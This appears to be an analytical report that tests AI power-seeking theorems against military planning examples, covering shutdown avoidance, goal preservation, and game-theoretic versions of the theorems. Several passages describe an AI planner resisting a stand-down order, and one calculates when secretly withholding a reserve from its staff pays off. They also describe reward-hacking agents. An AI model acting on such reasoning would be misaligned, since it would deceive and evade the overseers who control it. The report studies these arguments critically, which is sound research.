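Some military problems do contain exact copies. In *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues allocate resources among many tasks, assuming that work on one task does not affect the others. If two tasks are identical, such as attacks on two identical bunkers, exchanging their names gives an exact copy. Land campaigns are rarely so regular, because one road may be longer than another or one town's garrison twice as strong.

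A patient commander can ignore differences that only affect how long something takes. Differences in the odds matter more. Turner and colleagues leave sets of outcomes that are "almost similar" to future work, but their exchange argument still gives a weaker result for them. Put all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most average reward that the commander can lose by using the imperfect copy in place of an exact one. Suppose that committing beats holding by more than $2\varepsilon$ under a reward function $R$. Exchanging the rewards as before gives

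$$V_h(\phi R)\;\ge\;V_c(R)-\varepsilon\;>\;V_h(R)+\varepsilon\;\ge\;V_c(\phi R).$$

So every goal that favours committing by more than $2\varepsilon$ still has a partner that favours holding, but goals with a smaller margin may not.

In the reserve example with artillery, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the result covers goals that favour committing by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not apply to the orbit with extremely uneven stakes, in which committing won 66 to 54, because four of the five rewards lie within 0.01 of the top of the scale and committing never wins by more than about 0.1. The guarantee becomes very weak in ordinary combat. If the commander has only a 60 per cent chance of reaching the ending that serves as the copy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, and the result covers only goals that favour committing by more than 0.8.

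### Whose survival?

The shutdown corollary is about the agent's own terminal state, so its meaning depends on who the agent is. Suppose an army of 10,000 is retreating through a mountain pass, and its headquarters orders a rearguard of 600 to hold the pass to the last man. If the rearguard obeys, the rest of the army escapes and can later defend the capital, join an ally or counterattack. If it withdraws, the enemy traps the whole army.

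If the agent is the rearguard's commander, his death is a terminal state and withdrawing leaves him several other ways to end the war, so most reward functions make it optimal for him to avoid dying in the pass. But if the agent is an AI planner at headquarters, losing the rearguard changes only part of the state, and the planner goes on directing 9,400 soldiers. Sacrificing the rearguard leaves the planner three possible endings instead of the one it would have after saving it, so by the same reasoning most reward functions make the sacrifice optimal for a patient planner. If the agent is the government, it may outlast its army, and may even surrender the army to survive.

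If the staff switch off an AI planner or a strike destroys its computers, that is a terminal state for the planner. Neither military model contains such a state. The dispatcher works forever, and in Summers's model a launch site survives even when the asset beside it is destroyed. The shutdown corollary therefore does not apply to the planner's survival in either model unless someone adds a shutdown state.

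Modelling shutdown properly takes some care, because the war continues after the staff switch the planner off. A single "off" state would combine a future in which the staff save the bridge with one in which they lose it. If the planner's goal is to save the bridge, the modeller has to distinguish between these futures. A planner with a capable staff might then lose little or nothing by being switched off.

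### Power without a Markov decision process

Christian Tarsney's decision trees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* avoid several of these difficulties. A tree has an end, conditions can differ at every branch, and there is no discount rate. Some branches are choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. The agent maximises expected utility, where utility is the number its goal assigns to each final outcome.

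Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about from there. Tarsney then considers a "random agent", whose utilities come from an unknown distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike and leave every assignment of utilities possible, and it must give no weight to complete indifference. For a choice between two positions, A and B, he proves the following:

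- If A offers all of B's lotteries and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose A.
- If B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, so that A allows a small improvement on each of them in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose A.
- If A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B.
- If that relabelled copy lies strictly inside A's set, a random agent is more likely to choose A.

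The reserve decision falls under the third result, which guarantees only that holding is at least as likely as committing. The guarantee is no stronger because extra options don't always make an action more likely to be chosen. Suppose committing gives a 1/2 chance of ending with the bridge, 1/3 of ending with the town and 1/6 of defeat. Holding gives a choice between two lotteries. One has a 1/2 chance of the town and 1/3 of the bridge, the other has a 2/3 chance of the town and 1/6 of the bridge, and both have a 1/6 chance of defeat. Holding offers more lotteries, and the first is the same as committing with the bridge and town swapped. Yet a random agent is equally likely to choose either action, because it commits if it prefers the bridge and holds if it prefers the town.

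Tarsney also treats information and survival as forms of power. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns, so free reconnaissance could only add options. His argument about survival assumes that an agent can get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing as it would if it were destroyed. This need not hold for an AI planner, because a staff may wait for orders while the planner is on but idle, and return to its own plan once the planner is off.

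Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict, for every pair, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses two positions that translate easily into campaign plans. Suppose a war will end on one of four lines: the coast, the river, the foothills or the border. Under a delaying plan, the commander can rule out any one line, leaving the other three equally likely. Under an offensive plan, she can raise the chance of any one line to 1/2, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/6 each. Only the delaying plan can reduce a line's chance to zero, and only the offensive plan can raise one to 1/2, so neither plan's set of lotteries contains the other's, even after the lines are relabelled.

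A government that wants to avoid one line and is indifferent among the other three assigns that line a utility of 0 and the rest 1. It gets 1 from the delaying plan and 5/6 from the offensive. A government that wants one line and is indifferent among the other three gets 1/3 from the delaying plan and 1/2 from the offensive. These results are the same whichever line the government wants or wants to avoid, so the delaying plan is better for all four goals in the first orbit and the offensive is better for all four in the second.

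For goals in between, the delaying plan is better exactly when the second- and third-best lines together are worth more than the best and worst together. If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens half the time. Someone who knows nothing about the government's aims therefore has no basis for predicting which plan it will choose. They could predict better if they knew whether the government was hard to please or, as Tarsney puts it, "easy to please".

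These gaps matter less near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so no other position can be better for it. Expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many competing powers.

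His definition allows several people to have absolute power at once, as long as each would give way to the others. In his example, any of the friends ordering a pizza could choose the toppings because the rest would go along. The two sides in a war do not give way like this, and neither has absolute power while the other can still prevent an outcome.

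## Do war aims vary as widely as the theorems assume?

Most of the goals the theorems count are ones no government would set. Suppose a war can end with a government gaining a border province, agreeing to a truce on the present line, losing a province of its own or losing its capital, and the government values these endings at 10, 4, −10 and −100. The theorems count all 24 ways of assigning the four numbers to the endings, and each counts as much as the government's actual goal. In half of them the government would rather lose its capital than gain the province, and in six it likes losing the capital best.

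Turner and colleagues expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking "in the absence of prior information". There is far more of that information about a government's war aims than about the goals of an unspecified future machine, because governments publish demands, sign alliances and issue orders with the objective marked on a map.

### Weighing goals by the orders

In the reserve example, a patient commander should hold the brigade for every ending she might have to bring about except the bridge. Suppose an observer knows that she has been ordered to bring about one of the four endings, and assigns probability 0.8 to the bridge and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other three. Holding is then optimal with probability only 0.2, although three of the four possible orders still require it.

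The theorems also cover beliefs about goals, but permuting the observer's belief does not rescue the result. If the 0.8 moves from the bridge to the town, the ridge or the withdrawal, holding becomes optimal with probability 0.93. Three of the four beliefs therefore make holding very likely, as the theorem requires, but the observer's actual belief does not.

The proof shows how much breadth the conclusion really needs. It pairs each goal $R$ that favours committing with a partner $\phi R$, in which the bridge and the town have exchanged rewards, and the partner favours holding. Let $w(R)$ be the probability that $R$ is the commander's real goal. If every partner is at least as probable as the original, then

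$$P(\text{hold})\;\ge\sum_{R\text{ favours commit}} w(\phi R)\;\ge\sum_{R\text{ favours commit}} w(R)\;=\;P(\text{commit}).$$

Equal weights satisfy this condition, but so do many narrower beliefs. A planner can rule out every goal that rewards losing the capital and still reach the conclusion, provided that "hold the town" stays on the list and is at least as likely as "hold the bridge". If the orders probably name the bridge, "hold the town" has a probability of about 0.07, compared with 0.8 for "hold the bridge", and the conclusion no longer follows.

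### Ten hexes or one

Many board wargames divide the map into hexes, six-sided cells that regulate movement. Suppose an attack leads to one final position, the enemy's hilltop, and a withdrawal can lead to any of ten hexes behind the river. Of the eleven goals that each reward a single final position, ten favour withdrawal. If the designer merges the ten hexes into one area called "behind the river", without changing the ground or the forces, only two such goals remain, one for each action, and the preference for withdrawal disappears.

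The bridge with four places to dig in reversed a count in a similar way. Here it is easier to see which goals produce the count. Ten of the eleven goals each require the force to stand on one particular hex behind the river and give the other nine no value. A headquarters would more likely order the force to get behind the river, wherever there is room. That order puts a reward of 1 on each of the ten hexes and 0 on the hilltop, and its orbit also has eleven members. In the other ten members, the 0 falls on a hex behind the river, so the hilltop and the remaining nine hexes are each worth 1, and the commander is indifferent between withdrawing and staying on the hilltop. One goal in this orbit therefore favors withdrawal, and none favors staying.

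The strength of the preference therefore depends on how likely it is that anybody cares which hex the force ends up on. Suppose that with probability $q$ the government's values for all eleven positions are independent draws from one distribution, and that otherwise it gives the ten hexes a single common value. Withdrawal is then best with probability

$$\frac{10}{11}\,q+\frac{1}{2}\,(1-q).$$

This is 0.91 if $q$ is 1, and about 0.54 if $q$ is 0.1. The map does not determine $q$, so estimating it requires knowing something about the government.

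### Dreamland and the old lady

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) bases an objection about shutdown on the same weakness. He imagines replacing an AI agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem, entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Its states can stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. An engineer could do the same for an AI planner by replacing "off" with a thousand numbered standby settings.

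Thorstad thinks both available responses create problems. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then telling an agent about Dreamland would be an easy way to stop it from avoiding shutdown. The other is to reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the states are and value them alike. That reply gives up counting states, so the fact that shutdown is only one state can no longer explain why the agent would avoid it.

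A reasonable answer is that most goals people give a planner concern the world outside the machine, so they depend on how a campaign ends but not on the machine's standby setting. That would justify counting the endings separately. But this is a judgment about what people want, and by the same judgment the ten hexes behind the river would count as one.

Thorstad also asks what a count of permuted goals shows about an agent that has one goal. An agent that is unsure of its goal has no reason to consult the permutations in its own reasoning, because it already assigns probabilities to the possible goals and maximises expected reward. If the commander thinks there is a 0.8 probability that her orders name the bridge, she expects 0.8 from committing and at most 0.2 from holding, so she commits. The count might instead describe how easily the agent could have had a different goal. That reading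 depends on what Thorstad calls designer neutrality, the practice of assuming next to nothing about the people who choose the goal. He wants an argument that they could easily have chosen the other permutations.

In the 2026 version, Thorstad adds the example of choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, at −150 and −500, then three quarters of the permutations of the four values would favour a crime, but his conduct would be as predictable as before. Likewise, the number of ways a general could lose a capital does not make him more likely to want to lose it.

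This seems to be a valid objection to predicting behaviour from the count alone, but it doesn't settle whether goals go wrong in practice, or in which direction.

### An agent with random desires

One could drop orbits altogether and ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, does this for an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Sia's desires assign a number $D(W)$ to each way the world could turn out, $W$. Gallow spreads probabilities over these numbers without favouring any outcome. Every outcome has the same expected value, the chances of higher and lower values are symmetric around it, and learning how much Sia wants one outcome reveals nothing about how much she wants another. Sia then chooses the act $A$ with the highest expected utility,

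$$\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of $W$ if she performs $A$.

Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia, whose desires are random, is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. A bias appears when there are three or more acts. If the values of results are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of an act $A$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$, which is largest when the act has one certain result. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose a siege has one certain result, an assault has two equally likely results and an advance has four, and no two plans share a result. The spreads are in the ratio 1 to 0.71 to 0.5, and the plans are best with probabilities of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, so the bias towards the siege is slight.

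Choices made in stages can produce a much larger bias. In Gallow's example, Sia sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are four prizes and she must take one, she takes the first with probability 1/4, the same as for committing the brigade. So Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that an agent with random goals is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later.

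He denies that this is a bias towards survival or resources, using Russian roulette as his example. In a military version, a commander can go into winter quarters, which ends the campaign, or launch a raid with a one-in-six chance of destroying her force. If the force survives, she faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with a raid than with winter quarters, so, other things being equal, a commander with random desires is more likely to choose the raid.

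The biases can also conflict. When enemy artillery is in range, holding the brigade keeps more choices open for the morning but leaves more to chance overnight. Gallow wrote, in a comment on the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, that he had no idea which bias would be stronger when they conflict.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, which matters in war because governments change their aims. Suppose an AI planner will later choose between two endings, and the staff propose to give it new desires that would make it choose the first. If it keeps its old desires, it can choose whichever ending it likes better. Gallow puts the chance that it keeps them above one half. The chance is 2/3 if all the outcomes, including the one with changed desires, have the same distribution of values, because the better of two draws beats a third draw two times in three. Southan, Ward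 and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the underlying idea, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligent machine would probably bring catastrophe. A better than even chance in some decisions does not amount to a general drive for power. In the comments on his draft, he conceded that critics could attack his way of spreading probability over desires, but asked them which distribution he should use instead. That is hard to answer for a superintelligence that nobody has built, but the orders for a military campaign are a good starting point for choosing a distribution.

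### Errors in the stated aim

Turner and colleagues point out that their results do not depend on uncertainty about the goal, since they also cover a single known reward function. This helps less than one might expect, because the known goal may be an exception within its own orbit. An order to hold only the bridge is one such exception.

A better defence is that people may fail to write down the harmless goals. Thorstad himself lists some such failures. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few unwatered tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

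A small omission, such as leaving out an end date, can turn a modest aim into one that rewards lasting control. Suppose the government wants to hold a bridge for three days, until a relief column has crossed, and the staff give an AI planner a reward of 1 for every day that the bridge is in friendly hands. At a discount rate of 0.99, holding the bridge for three days gives a total reward of 2.97, and holding it for ever gives 100. The planner therefore has a reason to keep the brigade after the column has passed and to ask for reinforcements. If standing down means losing the bridge, a planner that obeys an order to stand down on the third day gives up 97 per cent of the reward it could have received.

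The staff arrived at this goal by leaving out a limit, not by shuffling rewards among states. This mistake is easy to make because a commander can state the purpose of an operation in a sentence, while a full list of its limits could fill a book. Leaving out an end date, or a frontier that troops must not cross, usually makes it worthwhile to gain more control. Errors in war aims may therefore tend to favour seeking power, for a reason that the theorems do not use. Experiments would be needed to measure how strong this tendency is.

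Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would take instructions so literally. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, because the purpose was to reduce suffering. But a chat answer is weak evidence of how a system will act during a long operation. Common sense also helps less in the bridge case, because whether the brigade should stay after the column has passed depends on the state of the front, which the planner may not know.

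A goal that rewards more control gives a planner some incentive to take it, but not necessarily an overall incentive, a distinction Carlsmith draws in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Whether an AI system has an overall incentive also depends on how good its best obedient option is, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, what happens if it fails, and whether it has time to use what it gains. Suppose the best obedient plan reaches the end state with probability 0.8. Secretly withholding a reserve raises this to 0.9 if nobody notices, but if the staff notice and replace the planner, the probability drops to 0.4. Withholding the reserve then improves the chance of success only if the probability of discovery is below one in five. Carlsmith thinks such drawbacks would hardly matter to a system that could take over the world very easily by many routes.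 A planner whose staff checks where the reserves are would still have to weigh them.

### Forces built before the mission is known

The assumption that goals vary widely fits much better at an earlier stage, when a country decides which forces to build. Force planners cannot work back from an end state, because there is no operation yet. A warship may serve for thirty years, under future governments and in unforeseen wars. Airfields and ammunition depots can also outlast the plans they were built for.

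POWER, in essence an average of optimal values over many goals, is close to what they ought to measure. A force planner builds first, learns the mission later and then uses what she has built. If $p(m)$ is the probability of mission $m$, and $V^*_m(f)$ is the value of the best result that force $f$ could achieve in it, she should choose the force that maximises

$$\sum_m p(m)\,V^*_m(f).$$

This has the same form as POWER, with her own estimates in place of an arbitrary distribution.

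Suppose a country can spend the same money on either coastal guns for a strait or a mobile brigade, and its planners consider four wars possible. The guns succeed with probability 0.9 in a war over the strait and are useless in the other three. The brigade succeeds with probability 0.5 in any of the four. If success is worth the same in each war, the guns are the better purchase only if the war over the strait has a probability above 0.56. The pairing condition is also easier to meet when choosing what forces to buy than during a campaign. A war that requires a northern port may be about as likely as one that requires a southern port, but once headquarters has signed an order in a campaign, no other order is as likely.

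Still, force planners know a good deal about their goals. No defence ministry wants to lose its capital, and a country with one dangerous neighbour will plan mainly for that neighbour. Some wars also matter more than others. If success at the strait is worth five times as much as success elsewhere, the guns have the higher expected value, 1.125 against 1, even when all four wars are equally likely. Flexibility also has drawbacks. Gallow mentions two that apply to nations as well as to agents: having more options takes more deliberation, and it can provoke resentment and competition. The case for breadth is therefore good but partial. It also concerns what people should buy in peacetime, and gives an AI planner in the middle of a campaign no reason to gather forces for missions it does not have.

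### Freedom of action under a fixed aim

NATO's preference for freedom of action guards against surprises in the field, so it doesn't show that the aims of a campaign vary as widely as the theorems assume. Suppose there were no surprises, and the commander could be sure of keeping the bridge by committing her brigade tonight. Three of the four single-ending goals would still favour holding the brigade back. A staff that followed the doctrine would commit it, because its orders don't include the other three endings.

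Limited aims fit the theorems even less well. A government that wants one border province may order its army to stop there, even if the road to the enemy's capital is open. Under the shutdown corollary, optimal policies tend to avoid any single final state, including stopping at the province, but the order makes stopping the most valuable one. Marching on would keep more final states available, but the government has already decided it does not want them.

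Aims change during wars. In 1950 the United Nations forces in Korea fought at first to drive the North Korean army back over the 38th parallel. After the landing at Inchon they tried to unify the country, and after China intervened they settled for a line near the old border. A commander in such a war has some reason to keep forces free for an aim that nobody has given her yet. But only a few aims were under consideration, and a change of aim should alter her decision only if it is quite likely. Headquarters might, for example, replace the order for the bridge overnight with an order for one of the other three endings. If success is worth the same in each case, she should hold the brigade only when the chance of a new order is above one half.

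## What happens to the theorems when an enemy responds?

So far, the enemy in the reserve example has been artillery with a fixed chance of destroying the brigade. A real opponent's decisions may depend on where the commander's forces are and what they could do next, and the theorems can allow for that. But if his decisions also depend on what the commander wants, the original proof fails.

### Three kinds of enemy

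Suppose the artillery is gone, and the enemy can instead close some of the three roads that the brigade would use in the morning. These roads lead to the town, the ridge and the rear, for the withdrawal. At dawn the commander sees which roads are closed and takes the best of those still open. The enemy cannot interfere with the bridge, so she is sure of it if she commits to it. As before, she is very patient, and the rewards of the four endings are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

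A scripted enemy follows a fixed policy. In each state $s$ he takes action $b$ with probability $\sigma(b\mid s)$, whatever the commander's goal is. If she takes action $a$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is then

$$T_\sigma(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

A scripted enemy is part of the transition function, so she faces an ordinary MDP, and the single-agent theorems apply whenever their other conditions hold. The script can be long and can react to her moves, as the ghosts do in Pac-Man. If the enemy has standing orders to close the ridge road every night, holding leaves her two possible endings, and the better of two draws averages 2/3.

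An uninformed enemy sees the brigade and knows what it could do, but doesn't know what the commander wants. He might close one road at random. Her best road then stays open with probability 2/3, and otherwise she takes the second-best. The best of three draws averages 3/4 and the second-best 1/2, so the POWER of holding is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23.$$

His rule depends only on what he can see. It stays the same when her goal changes, so she again faces an MDP.

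An informed enemy knows her goal and tries to give her as little as possible. He closes the road she most wants to use, which leaves her the second-best ending. If he can close two roads, she gets the worst of the three. Committing has a POWER of 1/2 throughout, and holding compares with it as follows:

| Roads the enemy closes | POWER of holding, scripted or uninformed enemy | POWER of holding, informed enemy |
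|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| One | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each figure is also the probability that holding is optimal, because the bridge's reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and so falls below any value $v$ in that range with probability $v$. Keeping her aim secret is worth 1/6 to the commander if the enemy can close one road, and 1/4 if he can close two.

An uninformed enemy may also react to the brigade's options. A force that could go to three places is more of a threat than one dug in at a bridge, so he may shell it because it is uncommitted. Suppose he leaves the roads open, and the shelling destroys the brigade with probability $p$. If "brigade lost" has a uniform reward like every other ending, the POWER of holding is $\tfrac34(1-p)+\tfrac12p$, which stays above the 1/2 for committing unless destruction is certain. That is hard to believe of a real battle, and it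 happens because a uniform reward makes losing the brigade good as often as bad. If losing the brigade is always worth 0, holding has less POWER than committing when $p$ exceeds 1/3.

### Why the proof fails against an informed enemy

In the original proof, Turner and colleagues fix the dynamics and vary the reward function, so the exchange argument pairs goals under the same dynamics. An enemy who knows the planner's goal changes the dynamics whenever that goal changes.

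Of the four goals that each reward a single ending, three favour holding when there is no enemy. Suppose an enemy can close one road. If the commander wants the town or the ridge, he closes the road to it, and if she wants to withdraw, he closes the road to the rear. Under each of these three goals, she gets nothing whether she holds or commits. Only the goal of having the bridge still favours one action over the other, and it favours committing.

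If he had closed any one of these roads without knowing her goal, she could still have reached two of the three endings. More roads wouldn't help her against an enemy who knows her goal. Even if the brigade could go to a hundred places, he would only have to close the one road she needs.

The result is different for goals that rule out one ending and are indifferent among the rest. Suppose one ending is worth 0 and the others 1 each. If the bad ending is the town, the ridge or the withdrawal, the enemy can close one road and the commander will still have a good one, so holding and committing are equally good. If the bad ending is the bridge, she should hold. This orbit therefore favours holding, while the orbit of single-ending goals favours committing. Neither action is optimal for "most" reward functions, because that would require that no orbit contradict the result. *Will artificial agents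 pursue power by default?* found the same split between goals that are hard and easy to please, in a choice between two plans with no enemy.

There are 24 ways to assign the values 10, 6, 4 and 1 to the four endings. With no enemy, holding is better in 18 of them and committing in 6. If an enemy can close one road, each is better in 12. If he can close two, committing is better in 18 and holding in 6.

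With uniform rewards, it is possible to work out how many extra roads make up for the enemy's interference. If holding leads to $n$ endings and he closes off the best $k$ of them, the commander's result averages

$$\frac{n-k}{n+1}.$$

This is greater than 1/2 only if $n > 2k+1$, so for each additional road he can close, she must keep two more open.

### A version that works in zero-sum games

The theorem can be repaired for an enemy who opposes the commander whatever her goal. The short argument below, which is this report's own, adapts the original proof to the minimax value.

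Suppose that after some action the commander has a list of plans, numbered $i$, and the enemy has a list numbered $j$. Let $u_{ij}(R)$ be her expected reward under $R$ when plan $i$ meets plan $j$, and let his payoff be the negative of hers. The minimax value of the game is

$$V(R)=\max_x\,\min_y\,\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,u_{ij}(R),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities with which the two sides choose their plans. Extra plans for the commander never lower this value, because she can give them a probability of zero. Extra plans for the enemy never raise it, for the same reason.

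Now suppose that swapping the names of certain pairs of states turns the whole game after committing, the enemy's plans included, into the game after holding, except that holding gives the commander some additional plans. Write $V_c$ and $V_h$ for the minimax values after committing and holding, and $\phi R$ for the reward function with the swapped rewards. If committing is better under $R$, then

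$$V_c(\phi R)\;\le\;V_h(R)\;<\;V_c(R)\;\le\;V_h(\phi R).$$

The argument follows the same steps as the single-agent proof. The enemy may well reply differently after the rewards are swapped, but the copy also contains his new replies, and the minimax value already accounts for the best of them. Each reward function that favours committing therefore has its own partner that favours holding, so holding is optimal for most reward functions.

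If only the enemy's plans grow, the argument reverses. Starting from a goal that favours holding, one gets

$$V_h(\phi R)\;\le\;V_c(R)\;<\;V_h(R)\;\le\;V_c(\phi R),$$

so committing is optimal for most reward functions.

For example, a force can cross a river to the left bank, which has two villages, or to the right bank, which has three. On the left, the enemy can close the road to either village, so the commander gets the worse of the two. With uniform rewards, the left bank's POWER is 1/3.

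Suppose the enemy can also close one road on the right, but the third village is out of range of his guns. That village adds to the commander's options without adding to his. The right bank has a POWER of 7/12 and is the better choice with probability 23/30. But if he can close any two of the three roads on the right, she gets the worst of the three villages, and the third village only gives him one more place to send her. The POWER of the right bank falls to 1/4, and the left bank is better with probability 3/5.

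Real moves usually change the options of both sides. An advance gives a force access to new roads but also lengthens its supply line, which the enemy can then cut. In that case neither half of the argument applies, and a planner can't determine which action is better from the theorem alone. She has to solve the game, as analysts have done for some air and attrition campaigns.

The repaired version also assumes an unusually hostile enemy, one who opposes every goal in the orbit, including withdrawal. An enemy who only wanted the bridge might gladly leave the road to the rear open.

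### Choosing at the same time

In these examples the commander chooses her road after seeing what the enemy has done, but often each side has to decide without knowing the other's choice. Suppose the town is worth 10, the ridge 6, the withdrawal 1 and the bridge 4. The enemy can close one road, and a brigade that takes the closed road gets stuck, which is worth 0.

If the commander can see which road the enemy has closed before she moves, the enemy closes the town road and she takes the ridge. Holding is then worth 6, so she should hold. If she has to choose without seeing which road is closed, and always chooses the same one in such situations, an enemy who knows her habits will close that road, and holding is worth 0.

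A mixed strategy does better. Suppose she takes the town road with probability 3/8 and the ridge road with probability 5/8. If he closes the town road, she averages $\tfrac58\times6=3.75$, and if he closes the ridge road, she averages $\tfrac38\times10=3.75$. No other way of choosing between the two roads guarantees her more. The bridge is worth 4, so she should now commit to the bridge, even though her roads and rewards haven't changed. The right decision depends on what each side knows when it moves, which a count of her options leaves out.

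Turner and colleagues allow only policies that fix one action for each state, although Thorstad describes their result as covering random policies too. The restriction is harmless in an MDP, but against an enemy who moves at the same time, it would lower the value of holding from 3.75 to 0.

The usual model for a series of simultaneous decisions is a Markov game. In each state, every player chooses an action, and the combination determines the next state. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use this model for teams of AI agents and note that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. The minimax argument also works for finite zero-sum Markov games, since it already lets both sides randomize. But its copy condition is harder to meet, because the exchange of names must preserve both the result of every combination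 of actions and what each side can see.

### POWER in games

Jacob Stavrianos, working under Turner's supervision, extended POWER to games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), which the two posted on LessWrong. In the comments, Turner recalls that he first thought of power in minimax terms, as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, but decided that this "wasn't quite right". The published definition instead takes the other players' strategies as given and measures how well a player could do in response.

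The setting is a Bayesian game. Each player receives a type, which stands for their goal, from a probability distribution that everyone knows. The players then choose their actions simultaneously, and each gets a reward that depends on their own type and on everyone's actions. Let $\sigma$ list the strategies of all the players. Player $i$'s POWER is

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i})\right]\right].$$

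Here $t_i$ is the player's type, $a_i$ is an action, and $a_{-i}$ is the actions of everyone else. The inner average covers what the others might want and do under their strategies. Player $i$'s own strategy does not appear because POWER measures what the player could get rather than what they actually get.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$, which is 0 in a zero-sum game. Stavrianos proves that in such a game

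$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma)\;\ge\;c,$$

with equality exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best reply earns at least as much as the strategy that the player is actually using, and the actual earnings add up to $c$. The excess over $c$ is the total that the players could have gained by replying better, each on their own, and it disappears only if everyone is already playing a best reply.

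For example, suppose the defender and attacker choose between north and south, with 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If the defender always guards the north and the attacker always strikes the south, the attacker wins every time, so his POWER is 1. But the defender could beat him by guarding the south instead, so her POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both toss coins, neither can do better than 0 on average, and the total is 0. Stavrianos makes the same point with a chess game between two beginners, either of whom could easily win by playing perfectly.

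Stavrianos derives from this a general principle he calls power-scarcity, which is that one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. He suggests that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. That would match an earlier conjecture he cites, that most agents will fight over resources once they are sufficiently advanced.

The theorem gives this only modest support. Its model includes no resources, and the game ends after one simultaneous choice. Stavrianos left games with a sequence of decisions for later work. At an equilibrium, each player's POWER equals that player's average payoff, so total POWER is constant because total payoffs are constant. If one army captures another's fuel depot, the two armies are in a new zero-sum game, and the other side loses whatever value the captor gains from the depot. But one has to analyse that game to find out whether the depot is worth anything,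 and whether it is worth the losses involved in taking it.

The total doesn't always fall as play improves, either. Suppose the defender always guards the north and the attacker tosses a coin. The attacker's POWER is 1, because he could always strike the south. The defender's is 0, because she breaks even on average whichever side she guards. The total is 1. If the attacker improves his play by striking only the south, he wins every time, but he also becomes predictable. Her POWER rises to 1 and his stays at 1, so the total rises to 2. The theorem guarantees that the total is lowest at an equilibrium, but a player can improve without moving towards one.

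In the comments on the post, Adam Shimi wrote that the result seemed obvious, because playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the other side less room to get what it wants. Turner replied that he had expected the players' total power to be constant whatever they did, and had not believed the theorem at first. He valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. Shimi warmed to the definition somewhat, but pointed out that applying it requires knowing what the other players will do. That is hard to know, especially for a military staff whose enemy works hard to hide his plans.

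Daniel Kokotajlo objected to a measure under which players have more power in total the worse they all play. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading because it would make a varying quantity look constant, and he believed the ordinary intuition was wrong. They did not reach agreement.

The disagreement is partly about what "power" means. POWER includes the opportunities that an opponent's mistakes create. A general wants to know about these, but she would be unwise to rely on them in a plan, because the enemy can correct his mistakes. The minimax value that Turner set aside seems safer to use when planning against a capable enemy.

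Another commenter asked whether power-scarcity holds outside constant-sum games, and Stavrianos answered that this was only a conjecture. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), describes two limiting cases, constant-sum games and games in which all players have the same payoff, and hypothesizes a general relation between how closely agents' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

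Li and Dennis instead measure how much one player could reduce another's expected reward by acting against them for a single step, which they call "1-step adversarial power". In their example game, two players can each earn 3 by trusting each other. A player who trusts gets nothing if the other turns hostile, while a cautious player gets 2 whatever happens. The hostile player's power is therefore 3 over a trusting player and 0 over a cautious one. If an agent subtracts $\lambda$ times the other player's power over it from its reward, caution is better whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

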